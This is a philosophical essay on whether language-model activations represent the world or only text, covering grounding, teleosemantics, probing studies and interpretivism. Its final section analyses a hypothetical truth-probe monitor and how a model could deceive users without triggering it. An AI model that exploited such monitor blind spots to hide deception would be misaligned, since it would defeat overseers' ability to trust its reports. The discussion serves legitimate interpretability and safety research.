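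Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system with access only to text could never learn what the text is about. They imagined an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns which signals tend to follow which, and then cuts the cable and replies to one castaway in place of the other. The octopus might reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but nothing has ever connected the signal for "coconut" with coconuts.

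### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer program could have a meaning that did not depend on the people interpreting them. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask the same question about the vectors in a language model. They distinguish five relations that people call "grounding":

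- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, as the word "Paris" is connected to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to perceptions and movements, such as the sight of a football pitch and the feel of a kick.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers achieve when they settle on a shared use of a word.
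- Epistemic grounding connects a word to stored information, such as a medical database.

They argue that only referential grounding can solve the problem. If we link "football" to a stored image of a pitch, we still need to know what makes the image about pitches, and the same question arises if we link the word to other words, other speakers or a database. They allow an exception for words like "and", whose meanings may consist entirely in the inferences they permit. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind, but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

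The final version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), takes two conditions for referential grounding from teleosemantics. An internal state must have a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

The first condition is easier to meet, because people write about a world they perceive and act in, so their text carries information about it. The link is indirect, but most people can think about enriched uranium even though their link to it is also indirect. Williams points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional. This is a serious problem for the claim that a state indicates a nearby coconut, but less of one for the claim that a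 state carries the information that coconuts grow on palms.

For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's *proximate* function, predicting the next token, from *ultimate* functions that it performs by doing so, such as describing something accurately. An ultimate function can be *world-involving*, meaning that the model's success depends on how things are outside the text. Pre-training rewards only next-token prediction, but Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer from this that a model does nothing else. We can reject that inference without knowing which further functions training created.

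### Functions from human preferences

In their summary of the paper for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière call fine-tuning their most straightforward argument and put forward the argument from pre-training more tentatively. The paper illustrates the first with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers that people have ranked. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer to a question $x$ and $y_l$ is the rejected one, the loss is

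$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ gives the model's current probabilities, $\pi_0$ gives its probabilities before this training, and $\beta$ controls how closely it must stay to them. Suppose that the judges rank answers only by how truthful they are. States that carry information about the world then persist because they help the model give true answers.

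However, truth affects the loss only through the judges' choices. According to the abstract of *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a conference paper, pre-trained states therefore represent facts about which words occur together, and fine-tuning redirects them towards human *beliefs*. For example, suppose the judges pick the true answer in 90 of 100 pairs, but pick the false one in the other 10 because they share a myth. A state that promotes true answers lowers the loss on 90 pairs and raises it on 10, while a state that promotes what the judges believe lowers it on all 100. Training will favour the second state if the network can distinguish what the judges believe from what is true.

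As with the invented citations, much depends on whether the judges check the answers. If they rely on memory, "what people like these judges believe" is at least as good a candidate for the content. The abstract also argues that a system can be competent about the world without having states directed at it, at least in the case of understanding.

Grindrod (2024) objects that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a system refers to things, since pre-training produces most of a model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that reference and impressive performance are separate matters, and that many simple organisms have states with content. This answers the objection as stated, but their argument applies only to the subjects on which the feedback rewarded accuracy. If no judge compared answers about Poland, fine-tuning gives us little reason to say that the model's states represent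 Polish cities.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, raises another problem. If a pre-trained model is already optimal, fine-tuning leaves it unchanged, and we would have to say that one of two identical models refers to things and the other doesn't. In reply to a similar case, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that history can make such a difference. Their later version also allows pre-training alone to create world-involving functions in some domains, which reduces the contrast between the two models. Fine-tuning can also sustain a weight without changing it, just as the opposing pushes from the horses and cows at night held our weight at 5/6. But if no example pushes on the weight at all, it is hard to see how fine-tuning could have given it a new function.

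### Functions from prediction alone

The argument from pre-training is that a model can save capacity by tracking situations, because there are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations. Suppose a model must name the capitals of 200 countries in reply to 50 differently worded questions. It could memorise 10,000 answers, but limited capacity favours storing 200 capitals and learning to recognise 50 kinds of question.

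This shows why a model would store something more general than particular sentences, but what it stores could still be about text. "The word that completes sentences about France's capital" is as economical as "the city that is France's capital", and both give the same answer wherever the texts are correct. The most economical variable may also not match any human concept, and Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that models have partly "alien" contents.

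Their main example is Othello-GPT, which predicts legal moves by using a code for the board. They expect functions like this only in limited domains with strict rules. But the example is of limited help in deciding whether language models represent the world or only text, because a program generated the random games and no physical board was involved. A list of moves also completely determines the position, whereas texts about Poland don't determine its capital, since they could all be wrong about it.

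Visual input alone would not make a model represent the world. The model CLIP is rewarded in training only for correctly matching images with captions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that it refers to things in the world. They are more hopeful about recent robot models whose training combines perception with action. In such models, some states may persist because they help the robot change its surroundings as intended.

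### Structural correspondence

Instead of asking what individual states carry information about, we can compare the relations among them with relations among things in the world. Let $f$ assign a city to each of a set of activation vectors. The vectors *structurally correspond* to the cities if, for some relation $R$ between vectors and some relation $S$ between cities,

$$R(v_1, v_2) \iff S(f(v_1), f(v_2)).$$

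For example, $R$ might be closeness in activation space and $S$ closeness on the earth's surface. In a rat's hippocampus, each place cell is most active in one location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. Some models of how rats plan routes use these links to find the shortest path to a goal. Many theorists think such a correspondence can help fix what the cells represent, so it seems that a similar correspondence could let language models represent cities they have never encountered.

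A match is too easy to find to establish representation by itself. We could pair any 100 vectors with 100 cities at random and say that $R$ holds between two vectors when their cities are less than 500 kilometres apart. The vectors would then match the cities perfectly, but only because we defined $R$ to make them match. We can avoid this by allowing only natural relations, such as distance in activation space. But the match might still be a coincidence, or the vectors might match the statistics of text, and match the world only because those statistics do.

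Williams therefore requires that the system *exploit* the correspondence, which involves two conditions:

- Causal sensitivity: later processing must respond to the relation between the states. If the neurons in someone's brain differed slightly in colour, their shades might match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades.
- Success relevance: how well the system performs its task must depend on how closely the relation matches the things. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids, but this would not help to explain how the frog catches flies.

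There is some evidence of causal sensitivity. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that language models named a country's capital partly by adding a particular vector to an activation. The vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" also turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams speculates that a model might work out the offset from "France" to "Paris" and apply it to "Poland". In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory explains how a transformer could use such relations. A transformer's attention heads compare pairs of activations directly, whereas older recurrent networks compress the text into a single state and have no operation for comparing activations.

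We need to know a model's task to assess success relevance. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would then fail at answering questions but succeed at predicting text. Like Shea, Williams uses training to decide which task counts, so a model with only pre-training has the task of predicting text. But this does not settle what its states represent, because it might use the real relations between countries and capitals as a step towards its predictions.

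### Maps recovered from activations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to recover a map from the activations of Llama-2 models. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places around the world, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from these activations, without training the models further. On places the probes had not seen, the probe for the 70-billion-parameter model accounted for 91% of the variance in the coordinates ($R^2 = 0.91$). Nonlinear probes did only slightly better. For places within New York City, $R^2$ was 0.36.

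Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that such a probe might create the map itself. If a model recorded only which country each place was in, the probe could learn where the countries are and put every place at the centre of its country. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training and then tested the probe on that country. For each place, they measured the proportion of other predictions that landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did. This proportion was 7% when the training included every country and 16% when it left out the country being tested, compared with 50% by chance. The probes tended to place the missing countries in the right direction but not at the right coordinates, which Gurnee and Tegmark considered weak evidence that the model itself contains the map.

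In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated part of the analysis without a language model. He represented each name by averaging fixed word vectors, such as those from Word2Vec. He also tested predictions of when historical figures died.

| Source of the vectors | $R^2$ for coordinates | $R^2$ for year of death |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word vectors | 0.50–0.59 | 0.42–0.57 |
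| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The language models did much better, but most of their advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Every method did poorly at ordering places within a country or people within a century. Barenholtz also tried fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name. These matched the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on coordinates and the smaller Llama-2 model on year of death.

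Geography shapes which words occur together, so even fixed word vectors carry information about the world. A good probe score therefore cannot distinguish a state that represents places from one that represents patterns in how people write about them, and it leaves open which of these Llama-2's map represents.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) traces such maps to simple statistics of the training text. We can see how this works with the months of the year. Suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the calendar, and falls off smoothly with that distance. Apart from a constant, the main pattern in the table of co-occurrences then gives month $k$ the coordinates

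$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{12}\right),$$

which lie on a circle. A model that compresses the table will therefore tend to arrange the months in a ring, even if it has no information about the seasons apart from what people write.

Colours show a similar pattern. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produced in three language models with a standard chart of how colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest. They did not expect a perfect match, because people's use of colour words depends on much besides perception. Here too, a model might exploit the match between its activations and colours, or only the match between its activations and how people use colour words.

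### Conceptual roles and chains of speakers

On conceptual-role theories, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, so a model's states could have meaning without any connection to the world. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that language models can have meaning in this way, since they capture how words relate to one another, and many meaningful words refer to nothing. The content of a horse feature would then depend on its connections with features for manes, riding and animals. The overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether the theory applies to these models, arguing that the inferences that matter for meaning in people also involve representations that existed before language, which the models lack.

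Relations among states also do not seem enough to determine what the states refer to. For example, the distances between Europe's cities are the same on a correct map as on its mirror image, so we cannot work out from them which direction is east. If the model also links one direction with sunrise, that direction is probably east, but only if something already connects its "sunrise" state with sunrise. A defender of conceptual role theories can reply that a rich enough network of relations fits only one part of the world, or that conceptual role was never meant to explain reference.

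Søgaard thinks relations between words can do more to establish what they refer to. Researchers have built bilingual dictionaries by lining up the geometries of word vectors from two languages, without any translated examples, and he argues this would be impossible if the models had learned only how words relate within one language. But matching "dog" with "Hund" connects one word with another rather than with a dog. Søgaard accepts this distinction and calls a match with some other representation of the world "weak" reference, as opposed to reference to the world itself. He suggests that models may get the reference of colour words mainly from their internal structure, and that of names mainly from the people who used them.

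The second suggestion comes from causal theories of names. The name "James" can refer to a man because someone gave him that name and others picked it up, even if they know little about him. Mandelkern and Linzen apply this idea to language models. They argue, as *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains, that the models' inputs are words with a history of use, not bare strings, so a model may inherit the words' reference. On this view, the octopus's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts because the octopus copied it from people who used it that way.

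This is a plausible account of what a model's *words* refer to, but it explains little about the model's internal states. A chatbot's word "Paris" could refer to the city even if no direction in its activations had the city as its content, and the model could have a state that represents Paris even if its words meant nothing. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words have literal meaning only if the right intentions lie behind them, that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions, and that deferring to other speakers cannot replace them. Probing a model for a map of cities would not settle either dispute about words.

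### Experiments that could separate the world from text

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is quite strong evidence that language models represent the world, although they leave open what exactly the models represent. Much of the evidence doesn't bear on whether models represent the world or only text. For example, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fitted curved shapes to Llama-2's activations for 17,381 places in the United States, but a more detailed map is still compatible with both interpretations. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gave models random walks through a made-up arrangement of fruits. It counts a model as having a "world model" if a linear probe can recover the arrangement, whether or not the model uses it.

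Interventions are more informative. Chen and colleagues (2023) trained probes for latitude and longitude, then pushed the activations for a city towards or away from its true coordinates. Pushing them away made two language models much worse at completing sentences about which country the city is in, and pushing them closer helped slightly. Williams points out that the models had only learned to predict text, so the experiment should have measured the probability they gave the actual continuation, not whether they named the right country. Williams adds that the experiment did not test whether changing how well the activations matched word statistics would have had a larger effect. A state that records only the country might produce the same result, which matters because much of Llama-2's advantage over fixed word vectors came from identifying countries.

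Williams proposes separately changing how closely a model's activations match the world and how closely they match word statistics. The two can differ because "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". An experimenter could make one adjustment that fits the activations more closely to the real capitals and another that fits them more closely to the word statistics, then see which improves performance more. A pre-trained model improves if it assigns a higher probability to the actual text, and a model fine-tuned with rewards for truth improves if it gives more true answers.

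The result would depend on which statistics the experimenter chose. "Sydney" may appear more often with "Australia", but "Canberra" presumably appears more often after "the capital of Australia is". If the states matched the real capitals better than the cities that appear most often with each country, a sceptic could propose that the states track this more specific pattern. A better test would use cases in which the world affects later text even though earlier text described it wrongly.

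Othello could provide such cases. Suppose a clerk sometimes writes down the wrong square, but the players continue from the real position. Some of their later moves will be legal on the real board but illegal on the recorded one. A model could predict the rest of the game better by detecting the mistake and correcting its encoding of the board. If it did, and if editing that encoding changed its predictions accordingly, its states would track the game that produced the text, even where the text recorded it wrongly.

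## Whether content is a fact about the network or depends on the interpreter

Two descriptions of a state could fit every experiment equally well, even in the Othello games with a careless clerk. A realist about content thinks that facts about the network, such as its training history, either decide between the descriptions or leave the content indeterminate, regardless of what we want to explain. Two other families of views, pragmatism and interpretivism, give the interpreter a larger role, and neither needs selected functions. Pragmatists say that we may ascribe a content when doing so helps us explain something. Interpretivists say that a system has whatever contents make the best sense of its behaviour and organisation as a whole.

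### Content as a gloss

Egan thinks that what a state tracks limits the content we can ascribe to it. We could say that someone's brain states represent a stock index only if they rose and fell with it, which would require some causal connection with the market. But a state usually tracks several things at once, and on this view, which of them we call its content depends on what we are trying to explain. Someone explaining the frog's role in its pond will say that its signal represents flies. Someone explaining how the signal keeps the frog alive will say "food", and someone explaining how the prey-catching mechanism works will say "small dark moving thing". These answers are compatible because they belong to different explanations.

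The same choice then determines which activations count as errors. A developer who wants to know why an image generator paints manes in the right places can label our feature "horse", so that its activation for a cow at night counts as an error. That activation is correct if a developer repairing the early layers instead labels the feature "horse-like outline".

A gloss of this kind links a mechanism, which we can describe in purely causal terms, to an ability such as seeing where things are. It also helps researchers track how information moves through a system. Sometimes it is only a placeholder, as when the vision scientist David Marr called a structure an EDGE, which Egan reads as standing in for a role that the finished theory would describe. Many labels on sparse-autoencoder features seem to be placeholders too, since researchers usually write them before they know what the later layers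 do with the feature.

In the comments on Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a reader objected that this separation between theory and gloss breaks down, because calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets it. We could describe the same events in the frog as chemistry. Egan replied that theorists do describe what they want to explain in such terms, but their explanation need not use them. This reply works fairly well for a neural network, where we can write down every multiplication without saying what any of them represents, but less well when we have to decide which multiplications belong together. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that neuroscientists face radical indeterminacy about vehicles as well as contents, which is awkward for someone who is a realist only about vehicles. Interpretability researchers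 have a similar problem, because two dictionaries trained on the same activations may share only a minority of their features.

Cao suggests that the notion of representation might link facts about wiring to facts about behaviour, or might just be shorthand for complicated combinations of physical states. Cao recommends asking what we want the notion for in each context. In a podcast from The Transmitter (2025), Cao was happy for neuroscientists to keep using the word for things that have little to do with mental representation, but saw harm in sliding between that use and the mental one and pretending to have an explanation.

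Realists answer that content is sometimes more than a gloss. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* argues that some areas of cognitive science make content part of the theory itself, and offers principles for recognising those areas. *What is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* (Richmond 2024) defends realism about explanations that mention representations, but holds that we can understand what they contribute without first defining the relation between a state and what it represents.

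### Interpreting a whole system

Egan denies being an interpretivist, since she thinks the vehicles play their causal roles whether or not anyone interprets them. Interpretivists start with the whole system instead. In 1973 Donald Davidson asked how we could work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis replied in 1974 by imagining that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from those facts. Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds a version for computers that starts from a system's algorithm, its computational states and history, and the relevant facts about its environment. Lewis's task was imaginary because nobody knows a brain that well, but researchers have nearly complete access to the computations of an artificial network.

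Many sets of beliefs and desires would fit the same behaviour, so interpreters need principles for choosing among them. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares two such principles, one from Davidson and one from Lewis. Davidson assumes that the subject's beliefs are mostly true, because otherwise we could not begin interpreting them. Lewis would also ascribe the mistakes that we would have made with the subject's evidence and training. If a model has learned only from flat-earth pamphlets, we should expect it to believe that the earth is flat on Lewis's principle, while Davidson's would lead us to look for some other topic on which it is mostly right.

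On Daniel Dennett's version, a system has beliefs and goals if we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having them. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, applies a similar standard to language models, saying that ascribing beliefs to a model is productive if its behaviour is coherent enough to support inferences about what it will do. On Dennett's standard, Swampman has beliefs as soon as he starts talking, because we can predict him as well as we could predict Davidson. Files A, B and C, which contain identical weights but have different origins, would either all have the same content or all have none.

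### Whole propositions

Researchers mostly label features with concepts, such as "horse" or "Golden Gate Bridge". Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a model represents an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The model's attitude also matters, since it may believe that banks often refuse loans to some group or have this as a goal. Chalmers therefore calls for *propositional interpretability*, which would identify a system's attitudes to whole propositions.

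The long-term aim is a *thought log*. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the resulting goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log would be infinite, because anyone who believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements, or only the most important attitudes. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, the log could use less demanding notions than belief and desire. In this weaker sense, even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have a goal of 70.

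Writing a log requires a theory of content to determine what goes in it. Chalmers finds two principles in most existing theories. On the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with in the relevant conditions, which may be those of evolution or training. On the use principle, it represents what it leads the system to deal with. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract contents such as addition or democracy. The use principle handles these better but often leaves several candidate contents. Many theorists now combine the two. Chalmers classes teleological theories under the information principle, which fits Neander's theory better than Millikan's, where content depends on the past success of the consumer, the system that uses the representation.

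Current methods recover only fragments of such a log. Meng and colleagues (2022) edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not name the Eiffel Tower when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called". The edit seems to have changed what the model produces in response to one phrase, more than what it believes. Feng and colleagues (2024) trained one probe to find people's names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name the model had bound to which country. Together the probes could recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, but only because the researchers had chosen the form of the proposition beforehand.

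### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask when a state is similar enough to a belief to be worth calling one. The table compares their four criteria with what a selectionist requires before saying that a state represents something.

| Criterion | What the state must do to resemble a belief | What teleosemantics asks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Give mostly true readings on questions that the model should be able to answer | True readings must help to explain why training kept it, even if they were rare |
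| Coherence | Roughly obey logic and probability, and survive rewording | No such requirement |
| Uniformity | Allow the same decoding on different subjects | No such requirement |
| Use | Guide the model's output now, in the way a belief would | Its past use must have contributed to success |

A frog's signal can mean "food" on Millikan's theory even though it fails the coherence and uniformity tests for belief. A random file of weights has no selected functions, but it could in principle pass all four tests. The two accounts also answer different questions, since teleosemantics is about what gives a state any content at all, while the tests are about belief, which is a special kind of state with content.

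Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate what they mean by use with a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. If we push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it recommends a newspaper instead, we have evidence that it was using that information. In one of their examples of coherence, the reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" should match the reading for "the dog is to the left of the cup", which says the same thing in different words.

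A state can meet each criterion more or less well. In tests of factual statements, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence, but treats the departures as something to study rather than a reason to stop attributing beliefs to the models. People's beliefs are not perfectly coherent either. Coherence is also different from confidence. If a probe gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, its readings are perfectly coherent, but the loss that Burns and colleagues used would penalise them by $0.5^2 = 0.25$ for being undecided. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) therefore suggests training several probes on larger sets of related claims, so that a uniform 50% can count as a coherent belief about a coin.

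In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy and moderately on coherence, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, and the results for single attention heads were particularly encouraging. This is better evidence for uniformity than Herrmann and Levinstein had in 2024, when they saw weak signs against it. But the criteria don't test whether training kept these directions partly because they tracked the truth, so a selectionist would still want to check the training record for this.

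The interpreter matters because Herrmann and Levinstein also require that the state be useful *to us*. They would not count a state that did everything a belief does if nobody could decode it. Whether a representation counts as uniform also depends on the available tools. Suppose that a model stores the truth of simple sentences in one layer and of complicated sentences in a later one. A probe that reads a single layer would find no uniform representation, but a better method that read the right layer for each sentence might. If someone published that method, it would be more natural to say that describing the model as having beliefs had become useful, which is all these criteria were meant to establish. It would be strange to say that the model acquired beliefs on the day of publication.

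### States without a human label

Some researchers hope to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, points out that this plan assumes that a network stores nearly everything it represents as directions in activation space, and that people can understand each direction by itself. The essay accepts that many directions stand for familiar things, but finds little reason to expect that all of them do.

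Suppose that a network repeats an internal step three times and uses one direction to keep count. We could not work out the direction's role from a list of the inputs that activate it, because the count is not a property of the input. But if we understood the procedure, we could easily state the content as "two repetitions so far". A selectionist could accept this content, since a later component stops at the right time only if the count is correct. The example shows that some contents concern the computation itself, but not that humans are unable to describe them.

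Other useful states may have no content. A unit with a constant output might keep later sums within a workable range, and training might preserve it for that reason. It would have a function, as a heart does, but it would not have to match any condition in the world.

A system can also behave as though it knew something that no single state represents. If a chess player chose each move by consulting an inner board, we would still have to explain how the player chose the move on that board, so at some point there must be processes that produce suitable moves without consulting another representation. The essay on the strong feature hypothesis calls this kind of representation *tacit*, a term it takes from Dennett. When AlphaZero prefers one chess move after searching through many continuations, there may be no state that represents its reasons. An interpretivist can still say that AlphaZero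 knows the move is better. Someone who ascribes contents only to particular vehicles would have no vehicle to ascribe this content to, and a safety check that examined features one by one would miss it.

Pierucci and colleagues consider states whose contents people can't express. They call the distinctions that a model represents and uses $M$, and the part of $M$ that human concepts can capture $H$. The remainder,

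$$X = M \setminus H,$$

contains what they call xeno-representations. Unfamiliarity is not enough to place something there, since we can understand a mermaid by combining concepts we already have. They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" describes these cases roughly, but the model might be tracking something more exact.

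To find candidates, researchers would look for a structure that recurs across contexts, has reproducible effects when they edit it, and gets weak or inconsistent labels. Interpretability research has mostly found familiar concepts, but this is poor evidence against such states because most methods start with a human label or favour results that someone can name. Inconsistent labels are not strong evidence for such states, since the method may have combined two ordinary features into one, or nobody may yet have thought of the right word. Mathematicians regularly invent concepts for patterns that earlier generations could not have described, and a member of $X$ would move into $H$ whenever someone invented a concept for it.

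A realist can easily accept content that nobody can express, just as bees' dances were about nectar before anyone had studied bees. Such content is harder to reconcile with pragmatism. If we ascribe content in order to explain, content that we can't ascribe explains nothing for us, and a pragmatist would do better to describe only the state's causes, effects and mathematical role. Among theorists of interpretation, Lewis allowed only propositions that a sentence of our language or Karl's could express, while Chalmers would also admit others and devise new notation for them.

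### A monitor for false statements

Suppose a company wants to detect when its model asserts something that the model itself represents as false. A truth probe has found a direction in the model's activations, and a monitor raises an alarm if the model asserts a statement that the direction marks as false. The probe classified 97% of the test statements correctly, but all of them were uncontroversial, so the direction could represent either truth or general opinion.

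Now suppose that truth and general opinion differ on 1% of the statements the monitor will meet in use. If the direction follows truth on those as well, its readings will still be right 97% of the time. If it follows opinion, they will be right on only 3% of those statements, and its overall accuracy will be

$$0.99 \times 0.97 + 0.01 \times 0.03 \approx 96.1\%.$$

The totals differ by less than one percentage point, although the second direction is nearly always wrong exactly where general opinion is wrong.

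A realist has to say what makes one label correct when two labels both explain the test results. The best reply is that the training history may favour one label even if the test results do not. If training never separated truth from opinion, the realist can say that the content is indeterminate, which does not make it whatever the company prefers.

Egan would answer that Millikan and Neander can agree on the frog's whole history and still disagree about what its signal represents. If we choose between their theories by asking which explains better, our explanatory aims are again helping to determine the content. Shea's theory gives the realist a partial reply. On that theory, training settles which success needs explaining, and it is not up to us which correlations directly explain it. Our interests may lead us to ask about the monitor without determining the answer. But this reply still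 assumes that content is what figures in this kind of explanation, and a pragmatist can regard that as one useful choice among several.

The pragmatist has to explain why a label that has worked on known statements should work on new ones. A good answer is that the prediction rests not on the label alone but on an account of the mechanism and what Egan calls the ecological component of a theory, which includes the reliable correlations between internal states and the normal environment. Past usefulness is a poor answer, since the rival label was equally useful. If the direction depends on cues that signal truth only in uncontroversial statements, we should not expect it to work on myths, whatever we call it.

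The pragmatist can add that realism doesn't guarantee that the monitor is reliable either. A direction could represent truth and still be wrong about nearly every myth, just as an eagle call can mean that an eagle is near even if it is usually a false alarm. This seems right, so a company can't justify trusting the monitor just by establishing the direction's content. It also has to test the direction on myths and find out what it responds to.

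Content still affects how we describe a failure. Suppose the model says people use only ten per cent of their brains, and the direction marks this as true. If the direction represents truth, the model is mistaken rather than lying. If the direction represents general opinion, its reading is accurate, but another state might mark the claim as false, in which case the model could be deceiving its user without setting off the alarm. Realists and pragmatists have the same reason to look for that second state and edit it. The edit may not make the answer more truthful, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, accurate beliefs also help a deceiver. If we made a deceptive model represent the myth as true, it might start denying the myth.

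An interpretivist would give the direction less authority from the start. If the model marks the myth as true but designs a brain study that makes sense only if the myth is false, the whole pattern may make more sense if we say the model disbelieves the myth. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give a related reason to look beyond probes. People sometimes *accept* a claim without believing it, as a lawyer might accept for a trial that a client is innocent. Both states guide what someone says, and both may be fairly coherent. But belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is practically at stake. The company could tell them apart by changing the stakes while holding the evidence fixed, and then doing the reverse.

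The monitor may also find no stable readings, for example if several probes keep giving contradictory answers about related statements. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* allows that the model may then have no beliefs about the subject, or that the probes may have missed the relevant states. In either case, the absence of an alarm does not show that the model is sincere.

Pierucci and colleagues also raise the possibility that the states behind a misleading answer don't match our distinction between true and false. A monitor for falsehood would then detect only part of what led to the answer. The company could still raise an alarm whenever such a state was active, even if nobody could say what it represented.
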